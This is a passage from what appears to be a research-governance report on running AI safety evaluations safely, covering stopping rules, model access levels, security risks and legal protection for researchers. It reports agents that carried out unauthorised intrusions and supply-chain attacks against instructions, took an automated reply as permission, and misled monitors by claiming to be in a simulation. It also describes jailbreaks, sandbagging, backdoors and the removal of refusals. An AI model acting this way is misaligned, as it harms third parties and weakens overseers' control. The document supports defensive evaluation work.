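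However, instructions alone are not enough. AISI later tested whether models would tamper with software that other people install, this time entirely in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to allow only listed local targets. The simulation put no real system at risk, but AISI considered the main weakness of its results to be that the model might have noticed the simulation and behaved differently.

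### Limiting who sees the outputs

In the biology trial, participants could use the AI systems only on the study's own devices and only during sessions. The researchers imposed this rule to keep the comparison fair, but it also prevented participants from using a model without safety classifiers outside the study. The intrusion team could similarly keep its model on laboratory computers and record every conversation.

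Not everyone running the study needs to read the model's answers. If a safeguard test only measures how often a model refuses, one person can check a sample of the full answers while the others work with the counts. This also exposes fewer people to the kind of material that made government auditors lose sleep.

Someone also has to decide which results can be shared outside the team. Hong and colleagues had approval from an outside ethics committee. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security also assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the three developers whose models the trial tested. The researchers report that the funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the study, but their seats on the board still gave them some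 influence over publication. A university copying this arrangement would do better to let funders advise without voting on publication.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing some test questions and keeping others secret. Outside experts can then judge whether the test is sound, while developers cannot train a model on the whole set. Secrecy also keeps the most hazardous questions out of circulation. The Forum's brief does not cover isolation or stopping rules, which limits its use for testing agents.

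### Deciding when to stop

A *stopping rule* states in advance what will end an experiment. For the human half of the intrusion study, the rule might be that a session ends if a volunteer's traffic reaches any machine outside the practice network. The team should name the person who makes that decision and a deputy for when that person is away. If the team waits until something goes wrong to set the rule, it will be deciding under pressure and with an interest in continuing.

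For agents, the rule has to work automatically. On 28 July, general security monitoring of data leaving AISI's systems raised an alert. AISI ended all its runs within about an hour, but some of the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. Anthropic took much longer to detect its incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic has since found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

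Evaluators cannot rely on a model to stop itself. One of Anthropic's research models abandoned an attack after concluding that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued. In the January incident, an early version of another model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Evaluators should therefore give agents a simple way to abandon a task, and treat doing so as a valid result.

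Researchers should also be careful with automatic replies. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Pausing the run until a person answers would be safer.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope. Monitoring the reasoning alone would be a mistake. Anthropic's new monitors, which review a model's reasoning after a run, missed the most serious incident because they also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. A simple rule that cuts the connection whenever the agent contacts an unlisted address is less vulnerable to such claims.

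### Securing or deleting what remains

At the end of a study, the team may be left with altered models, dangerous answers and working attack tools. The danger of letting such a tool circulate without a clear label became clear in 2025. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) at New York University built a prototype in which a language model ran a complete ransomware attack, in which criminals hold a victim's data or computers to ransom. The program contained only written instructions, and the model generated new malicious code each time the program ran. The researchers recorded the traces it left to help defenders recognise such attacks.

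A security firm mistook the prototype for real malware. The mistake was understandable, because the prototype behaved like real malware and an analyst can't tell from a file what a researcher intended. The team should have kept every copy under its control or labelled each one clearly as research. A label could give the university, the project and a contact whom the finder can check independently, since a criminal could copy the label. The researchers could also make such a program run only on named test machines. These steps take little time and spare defenders a false alarm about what criminals are already doing.

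Altered models are harder to secure because a copied file works as well as the original. If the team removes an open-weight model's safeguards, it should keep the altered weights encrypted on a computer without public access and list who can open them. It should delete the weights, including backups, on a date set at the start. Another group can often check the result by applying the method to the public model, so the team seldom has a good reason to keep the altered version indefinitely.

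A team should, however, keep its logs in restricted storage for an agreed period after a study, along with a record of the software version, the configuration and who approved it. If it deletes everything when the study ends, it may never learn that one of its agents reached a stranger's computer. Anthropic could investigate runs from months earlier only because it had kept their records, and it missed the January incident at first because its search had overlooked a set of transcripts.

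The team must also clean up anything the study leaves on systems outside its own. One of AISI's agents left accounts and files on a public website, and later agents found and used them. AISI worked with the site's operator to remove the accounts and files. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a malicious package that was online for only about an hour but still ran on 15 real systems.

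### What a university group can afford

A university could not easily repeat the biology trial. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours, and the trial also needed a laboratory and staff. Even so, it was too small to answer its main question. The intrusion study has only forty volunteers, so it should measure how far each one gets through the attack as well as whether they succeed. Otherwise, the researchers may expose people and networks to some risk and learn almost nothing.

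Many of the other precautions take little more than staff time, including a threat model, reserved web addresses, clear instructions to the agent, a time limit and a deletion date. Blocking internet access is usually easier than supervising it. AISI has also published a sandboxing toolkit, parts of the software behind its own evaluations, and tools for reading long records of agents' work. These spare a small team from building everything itself, but they don't replace judgement. AISI's own incident happened nearly a year after it published the sandboxing toolkit.

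Small teams have the advantage of fewer records to review. If the intrusion team runs its agent fifty times, two doctoral students can read every record, whereas Anthropic, in its widest search, had to scan about 481 million transcripts and use Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. But two students can't monitor long runs continuously. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the team would need automatic monitoring or would have to limit each run to the working day.

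Most university groups cannot safely test a highly capable agent on the open internet. AISI had a security team watching its systems and still needed two months and help from a national agency to resume most of its testing. A group without such support should use a simulation, even though the agent may recognise it as one, or work with an institute that can supervise a live test.

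## What kinds of access studies need, and how access is secured

How much a research team can learn about a model depends on the access its developer grants. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels according to what outside evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have.

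Access level 1 (AL1) is *black-box* access, in which evaluators send the model inputs and read its outputs. As Charnock and colleagues define it, AL1 also gives evaluators much more than a customer gets. They can switch off the safety filters, read the model's written reasoning and use a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. The developer gives them the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), a list of the dual-use topics in the training data and figures on how well the filters work. They have at least 20 working days. A university team with a paid account has almost none of this, so it works below AL1.

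AL2, or *grey-box* access, adds a partial view of the model's workings. Evaluators can *fine-tune* the model (train it further on examples they choose). They can also see the probability the model gave to each word it wrote, and how the safety filters responded. The developer describes its own testing methods in detail.

AL3 is *white-box* access, which lets evaluators read and change the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They can also use its *gradients*, which show how a small change in each internal number would raise or lower a chosen score. The developer gives them its full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data, and they have more than 20 working days.

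Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 for cases such as a very large jump in capability where the release decision depends on the result. Other researchers draw the boundaries differently. Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels but place the model's raw reasoning at AL2, and an influential earlier paper counts fine-tuning as white-box access. A published study should therefore name its access level and list what its authors could do with the model.

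The access levels are also easy to confuse with the four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which describe how much confidence an audit of a company deserves. AAL-1 is the best current practice, and at AAL-4, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. A team with AL3 access to a model could still provide little assurance about the company if the team could not check that customers were using the same model.

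### Does a model that refuses still hold the knowledge?

Suppose a closed model refuses to explain a dangerous laboratory procedure. The developer says it kept the procedure out of the training data, so the model cannot reveal it. A researcher suspects that the model did learn the procedure and was only trained to refuse. If she is right, someone could extract the procedure by finding a new jailbreak or stealing the weights.

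A researcher with an ordinary account can try jailbreaks. If one works and an expert confirms that the answer is correct, she has shown that users can get harmful information from the model. If none works, she has learned little, because she can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. She also can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer.

Full AL1 access helps a great deal because the helpful-only version hasn't been trained to refuse requests, so a correct answer shows that the model has the knowledge. A wrong answer is harder to interpret. The model may lack the knowledge, the researcher's prompts may be poor, or the model may be *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. The model's written reasoning may contain clues, but models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

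At AL2 she can look at probabilities. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of token more or less random. Suppose the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting its reply with a word that leads to an answer instead of a refusal. A researcher who sees only outputs would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of observing this at least once, whereas a researcher who can see the probabilities needs only one query. Seeing the probabilities also lets her give the model multiple-choice questions about the procedure and compare the probabilities of the four options, even if a refusal is more likely than any of them. If the correct option is consistently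 much more likely than the others, the model probably has at least some of the knowledge.

Fine-tuning is a stronger test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. The researcher has to leave the procedure out of her examples, because otherwise she may teach it to the model. She could train the model to answer other kinds of question that it normally refuses, then ask about the procedure. As a control, she could give the same training to a model known to lack the knowledge. If only the model being tested then explains the procedure correctly, it almost certainly knew it already. If neither does, the tested model may lack the knowledge, or her fine-tuning may have been poor. Developers can spend weeks or months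 finding fine-tuning settings that work, so a failed attempt by an outsider with 20 working days is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

With AL3, she can examine the model without relying on its written answers. She could record its activations as it processes true and false statements about the procedure, and train a *probe*, a small classifier, to tell the two apart. If the probe also classifies new statements correctly, the activations contain information that separates true steps from false ones. Casper and colleagues give a similar example about political flattery. If no classifier can predict from a model's internal state whether the user is conservative or liberal, this is better evidence that the model won't tailor its answers to the user's politics than any number of sample conversations.

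Probes can mislead, however, because the false statements may differ from the true ones in style, and the probe may have learned to detect style rather than truth. Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may be unable to assemble it into usable instructions. The researcher could therefore also suppress the activations associated with refusal, much as abliteration does, and ask again. A correct answer would show that the model can produce usable instructions.

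Tests at any of the three access levels can prove that a model has the knowledge, but not that it lacks it. Still, a model that fails every test at AL3 is much more likely to lack it than one that has merely refused a few hundred prompts. Testing what ordinary users can get out of the model, however, requires only the finished product's outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes this case for black-box access, which it considers the minimum for an informative audit because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice.

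### The case for deeper access

Bucknall and Trager (2023) published the first detailed study of the access researchers need, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They reviewed published papers to see what access each kind of research used, and interviewed AI researchers. They divided access into sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning the model, inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and having background information such as the training data.

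They found that many tests of what models could do needed only the ability to query the model, preferably after fine-tuning. The need for deeper access was greatest in *interpretability*, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, where researchers often had to both inspect and modify the internals. The interviewees thought mature interpretability methods would be especially valuable for judging whether a model was safe, but disagreed about how attainable such methods were.

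Limited access also led some researchers to drop work on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. The review of published papers is therefore a poor guide to what access researchers need, because it leaves out studies that nobody could do. The interviews partly correct for this, although people asked what access they would like have little reason to limit their requests.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build research APIs. An API, or application programming interface, lets a researcher's program send requests to the model. A research API would give trusted researchers fine-tuning, logits and more information about the model. It would also offer families of related models, such as the same model before and after safety training, and keep old versions available after new ones came out. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024)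 also called for stable, clearly labelled versions. Keeping a version available reveals nothing about how it works, so developers have little reason to object on grounds of secrecy. For the intrusion study, a stable version would help more than any view of the model's activations, because the model could not change halfway through.

Casper and colleagues make the fullest argument against relying on outputs alone. Testers choose which questions to ask, so their results partly reflect their own assumptions. A developer that knows the questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Outputs also give little information about why a model failed, so the developer may train it on the failed examples and leave the cause in place. With access to the model's gradients, a program can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, including nonsensical-looking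 strings that a human tester would be unlikely to try.

This evidence is strongest for models that process images, because a program can follow the gradient by adjusting pixels in tiny steps, which it can't do with words. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. Their better argument is that the two approaches find different faults, so a team that uses only one will miss some. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, and the word "always" is hard to defend.

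Charnock and colleagues compare these arguments with the access developers allow. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, whereas the EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most tests. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that fail. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government institutes more access, including to several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can clearly provide AL2.

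These papers make a weaker case for AL3, because by January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a closed model. The methods had worked well on openly available models, so it is reasonable to expect benefits for closed frontier models too, but nobody has yet demonstrated them. The papers are also less independent than they look, because Bucknall is an author of Casper and colleagues' paper and Casper is an author of Charnock and colleagues'.

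Developers put more emphasis on the purpose of a test. The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments distinguishes three purposes: confirming a developer's own results, testing its safety claims by other methods, and supplying expertise it lacks. Someone reviewing a developer's methods needs its test designs and scoring rules more than its weights, while someone repeating a test needs a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts, which the Forum admits are often difficult to provide. Matching access to purpose is sensible, but the Forum recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", and under current arrangements the developer usually decides when that is.

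A developer can't always make up for shallow access by providing more documentation. Charnock and colleagues point out that backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, can be very hard to find from the model's outputs, even for evaluators who have the full training data.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that it could help someone steal the model or tamper with it. Hurel and colleagues tried to make this objection more precise with their Access–Risk Matrix, which the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published in May 2026. The matrix, produced by a Google-funded taskforce, sets types of access against categories of security risk and rates most of the combinations high, medium or low.

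The report's summary describes six types of access and seven categories of risk, but the printed matrix has eight rows for access and eight columns for risk. It has more rows partly because it separates training data from evaluation data. The extra column is *weaponisation*, the use of a model to do real harm, which the summary treats as an outcome of the other risks. The table below reproduces twelve of the matrix's cells.

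| Type of access | Model theft | Model manipulation | Jailbreak or safety bypass | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | N/A | High | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | N/A | Medium | N/A |
| Changing its internals | Medium | High | High | High |

Querying carries a medium risk of theft because someone could train a copy on the model's answers, which is called *distillation*. Reading the internals carries a high risk because an evaluator could copy the weights themselves. Someone who can change the internals can remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. *Access persistence* means that an account still works after the evaluation ends.

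A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much more difficult without it. A medium rating means that the access makes the harm meaningfully easier, and a low rating means that it contributes only indirectly. The ratings are expert judgements based on published research, reported incidents and consultations with experts. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and open to change, note that some of the threats are hypothetical, and want the matrix refined with records from real evaluations.

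Developers could easily misuse the ratings to justify refusing access. The ratings do not estimate how likely an evaluator is to do harm, or how much risk the evaluator's access adds beyond that of public access. Querying has a high rating for jailbreaks, but that does not justify refusing a university, because every paying customer can already query the model. Some cells are also debatable, such as the one that marks access persistence as not applicable to reading a model's internals, since a forgotten account with that access could leak information for months.

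Hurel and colleagues pair the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls. To prevent theft, the developer is responsible for technical measures, such as protected computing environments from which nobody can export the weights. The developer and the evaluator share responsibility for reviewing session logs, screening staff, storing transcripts securely and agreeing when to destroy data. To guard against jailbreaks, the developer isolates any fine-tuning, and both parties agree on a limited testing period and on how to report flaws. To keep access from continuing after the project ends, the developer makes login details expire automatically, and both parties work through a closing checklist.

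The list assigns no control to the evaluator alone, which is fair to small research groups because they cannot secure a developer's servers. But the shared duties still require a university to have someone who can screen staff, respond to breaches and negotiate contracts. The list also has no entry for model manipulation, although changing a model's internals is rated high for it. One precaution is to give researchers a separate copy of the model on the developer's computers and delete it afterwards, so that their changes cannot reach customers.

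### Ways to grant access without losing the model

In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its new language model, LLaMA. Hurel and colleagues report that the full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A developer that wants to keep a model closed therefore has good reason not to send out copies. It can instead let researchers work on the model through a richer API, at the developer's premises or in a secure computing environment, and can set a time limit on any of these.

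A richer API can offer most of the benefits of white-box access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Researchers send instructions, and the developer's computers run them on the model and return the results. In one version that Casper and colleagues describe, researchers develop a test on a mock model to which they have complete access, then submit the test for the developer to run on the real model.

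Deciding which results are safe to return is difficult. Log-probabilities, the form in which APIs usually report token probabilities, can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Certain combinations of weights and activations might even allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling developers' objections to particular requests. Developers should not judge their own objections, and the independently mediated access programme that Mozilla proposed would be a good place to settle them.

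An API is probably the cheapest option for a university. The team needs good programmers and money for computing, but nobody has to travel. The team does lose some independence, because it can run only the experiments that the interface allows and the developer can see what the team is testing, perhaps months before publication.

Work on the developer's premises is more flexible, because researchers can use the model directly under supervision. Other industries accept the expense of on-site work. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. But working on site doesn't guarantee full access, and METR's embedded staff at Anthropic can't see the model's architecture.

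This is likely to be the hardest arrangement for a university. A lecturer can't easily leave her teaching for a month, and security screening might exclude the foreign student in the intrusion team. Confidentiality is also a problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of a team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This may suit a large audit firm, but in a team of four it could leave a doctoral student unable to see the evidence behind her thesis or defend it in public.

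A secure computing environment may use an *enclave*, a protected part of a computer that can process data without revealing it to the people who run the machine. An enclave can hide the model's weights from the researchers and the test questions from the developer. Keeping the questions secret would be especially valuable to academics, who often want to reuse a test for years.

However, the technology is not ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably need to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations. They add that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time. A university would need a specialist engineer or would have to rely on the developer's engineers, and relying on the developer would weaken the protection for the university's secret questions. Experiments would likely also be slower.

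Time-limited credentials are login details that stop working on an agreed date. They cost almost nothing and close accounts that would otherwise be forgotten, but they don't stop anyone from copying information before then. They also fit academic work badly, because twenty working days is hardly enough to recruit forty volunteers, and a journal's reviewers may ask for another experiment long after the account has closed. A university should therefore ask for the right to reopen access to the same version of the model until the paper is published.

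Most studies don't need every available protection. A team that only wants log-probabilities could use API access that expires on a set date, and a supervised room would add expense without making anyone much safer. Researchers who want to change a frontier model's weights could reasonably expect to work on an isolated system, have their activity logged and visit the developer's offices.

### Open-weight models as an alternative

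Researchers who download an open-weight model don't need any of these arrangements. The developer can't close their accounts or watch their experiments. They can read and change every weight, keep the same version as long as they like, and give other groups everything they need to repeat the work. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that open models may help assessors replicate tests.

She still may not have everything in AL3, because that level includes information as well as access to the model. Many developers publish the weights but not the training data or internal test reports. In the example of the dangerous procedure, she could fine-tune the model, build probes and suppress its refusals, but without the training data she couldn't check the developer's claim that it had left the procedure out of that data.

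Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, which is their main scientific drawback. The gap varies with the task, so a team should measure it on the skill it is studying rather than rely on a general ranking. Testing a model that can't break into the practice network reveals little about how a more capable model would do it. Open-weight models also lack the safeguards that developers put around their closed products. Researchers can add their own filters, but the results won't show whether a developer's filters work.

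Some findings from open models carry over to closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that researchers designed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the gradients of an open model. A university can therefore develop a method on an open model and test it on a closed one with far less access than it would otherwise need. The test is essential because models differ in their training, and an attack that works on one may fail on another. Probes carry over even less well because they depend on a particular model's activations, so researchers must train a new one for each model.

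For some questions, an open-weight model is the best subject even if closed models are more capable. If the threat is a criminal who downloads a model and removes its safeguards, the team should test the models that criminals can download. A closed model a few months ahead may still give early warning of what will soon be freely available.

Cost limits this option too. An open model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, so a laboratory would need at least ten processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. Fine-tuning all the weights needs several times as much memory. Smaller models cost less, but groups that use them may miss behaviour that appears only in large ones.

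Universities could share a service that hosts a large open-weight model and lets many research groups inspect its activations remotely. It would work much like a developer's research API, but the universities would decide which experiments to allow and how long to keep each version of the model. They would also have to secure the service, since outsiders who can change a model's internals could use that access to remove its safeguards. Theft would matter much less because the weights would already be public, but the operators would still need to check who was using the service and keep each group's altered models separate.

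## Terms of service, the law and protection for good-faith researchers

To test a closed model, a team must open an account and accept the developer's *terms of service*, the contract between the company and its users. The terms usually include a *usage policy*, which lists what users may not do with the model. Anyone who breaks the policy therefore breaks the contract, and the developer can close the account or sue.

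### How a safeguard test breaks the rules

OpenAI forbids individual users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". A successful jailbreak does this, so a student who finds one breaches her contract even if she asked for something harmless and reports the flaw the same day. OpenAI also forbids users to extract output automatically, so she might breach the terms by running a script that asks the chatbot a thousand ordinary questions and saves the answers. OpenAI's *Education Terms* and its 2025 agreement for businesses and API customers contain the same ban on bypassing safeguards, so using a different kind of account wouldn't make the jailbreak permissible.

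The intrusion study would be in a stronger position if it used Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic prohibits users from creating malware or bypassing security controls without authorisation, but makes an exception for lawful security research on systems the researcher owns or has the owner's permission to test. The team owns its practice network, so the volunteers may attack it. If Anthropic's automatic safeguards block them anyway, the team can apply to the company's Cyber Verification Program for adjusted access. A jailbreak study is in a weaker position because it attacks Claude itself, which belongs to Anthropic. The exception would apply only if Anthropic had authorised the test or the test fell within a bug bounty (a scheme that pays for reports of flaws) or a disclosure policy.

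Such policies often suit security testers better than academics. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Anthropic's disclosure policy covers testing whose sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability, and allows only what is needed to prove it exists. One successful jailbreak may prove this, but a researcher measuring how often the jailbreak works may have to repeat it thousands of times.

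*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of service that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. It found that the restrictions varied substantially in how strict and specific they were, with particular complications for security research, computational social science and psychology. A study that compares models from all five companies may therefore have to satisfy five sets of rules. The team should save a dated copy of each at the start, because companies can change their terms during a project.

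### Documented cases and feared ones

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper withholds most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were or whether any were justified.

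The paper describes only one case, in which the artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so this isn't independent evidence, but he had published his findings under his own name.

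A suspension can damage more than the study that caused it. A researcher may lose transcripts from her other projects if she hasn't saved them elsewhere, and she may wait a long time for a review. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025, or about 7,900 a day, but this total doesn't show how many belonged to researchers. Anthropic has since added warnings to its possible penalties, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the policy. A warning would give an honest researcher a chance to explain, but Anthropic can still suspend an account without warning the user first.

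Longpre and colleagues describe no case in which an AI developer sued a researcher over a safety test. A developer could sue for breach of contract, but to recover much money it would have to show that the test had caused it a loss. Longpre and colleagues worry more about two American statutes.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Victims can sue under it, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. A paying customer has permission to use the model, but a jailbreak might exceed that permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. This should help researchers, but the court left open whether contractual limits count or only technical barriers do, and a developer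 could argue that a safety filter is a technical barrier.

OpenAI has made a similar accusation, though not against an academic. When the *New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement, OpenAI tried to have claims dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. OpenAI was defending itself against a wealthy opponent that had sued first, so the accusation is weak evidence that the company would sue a university.

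The other statute, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, generally prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) explains. A developer might claim that its filter protects copyrighted software. Wilful violations for commercial gain can be crimes, but few academics would meet that description.

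Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been that prosecutors should not bring Computer Fraud and Abuse Act charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. That definition would easily cover a test that tricks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data, but it might not cover a test of whether the chatbot gives worse medical advice to women. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing, and it offers no defence to someone who generates images that are illegal regardless of purpose.

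Fear of these laws can affect research even if nobody goes to court. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers may choose milder attacks than the ones they think most important, or share their results only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues. They acknowledge that it excludes people who were put off such research altogether, so it may understate the problem. However, people campaigning for protection have some reason to emphasise the danger. Social media research offers a clearer precedent. In 2023, more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared a lawsuit from its owner, Elon Musk.

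### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024. The table gives their findings on protection and enforcement.

| Company | Safe harbour | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave reasons for enforcement | Allowed appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Google | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Partly | Yes | No | No |
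| Inflection | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Meta | Partly | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | Partly |
| Cohere | Partly | No | No | No |

The partial safe harbours had different limits. Anthropic and Meta protected only conventional security research, such as work on unauthorised account access, and kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere permitted deliberate attacks on its models if researchers immediately reported any harmful output and used it only to document the attack, but it made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, though the paper still described the scope as unclear. Its authors had emailed OpenAI to ask how the usage policy applied to research and received no reply.

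These findings are out of date, and a team should not rely on them. OpenAI still invites good-faith researchers to report vulnerabilities, and its bug bounty page gives the detailed rules. Since OpenAI's ordinary terms forbid users to bypass safeguards, a team planning a jailbreak study should ask the company to confirm in writing that the bug bounty rules cover its work.

The paper proposes two kinds of protection. Under a *legal safe harbour*, an AI company promises not to sue people for good-faith research. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it promises not to suspend or restrict their accounts. A researcher needs both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end her project by closing her account. Neither promise would require the company to give her a model without safeguards. The legal promise would cover only civil claims by that company, so a prosecutor could still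 bring charges.

In return, researchers must obey the law and follow the company's disclosure policy, which may set a waiting period before publication. A post by eight of the authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University adds duties to protect privacy and to avoid harming users or disrupting the company's business. A researcher who claims the protection may have to justify her conduct in court. The proposal's most important condition for companies is that they not be the sole judges of good faith. Otherwise, a company could withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

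More than 350 people signed an open letter, published alongside the paper in March 2024, asking companies to adopt both protections. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), who had co-written the paper, then made the case to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers but had not done the same for people who study AI safety.

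### The copyright decision and HackerOne's framework

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. Security researchers already had one when, in 2023, Jonathan Weiss asked for another that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias, and let them share their methods (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Supporters wanted it to cover research on other harmful outputs too. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024), a submission from the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics, cited the number of signatories to the open letter as evidence that legal uncertainty was discouraging research.

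Opponents replied that the petitioners had not proved their case, including the claim that the research would not infringe copyright. The Copyright Office recommended a refusal, and the Librarian of Congress accepted the advice in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office, agreed that the research mattered but attributed researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their own platforms. An exemption therefore "would not ameliorate their concerns", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. Her recommendation differed from that of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

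Perlmutter was right about suspensions, because an exemption from copyright law can't make a company reopen an account. Her reasoning may reassure researchers slightly, since she didn't regard section 1201 as the main obstacle. But she didn't establish that jailbreaking is lawful, so a cautious university lawyer would have preferred the exemption.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, has tried to fill the gap by contract. In January it announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms and support researchers if someone else pursues a claim over authorised work. The first commitment is especially useful because liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on whether access was authorised.

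HackerOne's safe harbour framework covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts it, and a researcher jailbreaks the bank's chatbot, which runs on a model from OpenAI. The bank can promise not to sue her and can support her in a dispute, but it can't stop OpenAI from closing her account. HackerOne's announcement names no company that had adopted the framework. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to adopt the framework separately.

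HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the guidance on its older framework for security research, tells both sides in a dispute about good faith to look to common practice in the field. It also advises researchers to ask before they do anything borderline. Relying on common practice is fairer than leaving the decision to the company, but it will work less well for AI safety, where researchers have had less time to agree on what that practice is.

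### What the EU code promises

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains more specific promises. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers providers of the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act classes as posing *systemic risk*. The chapter provides for outside testing before and after release.

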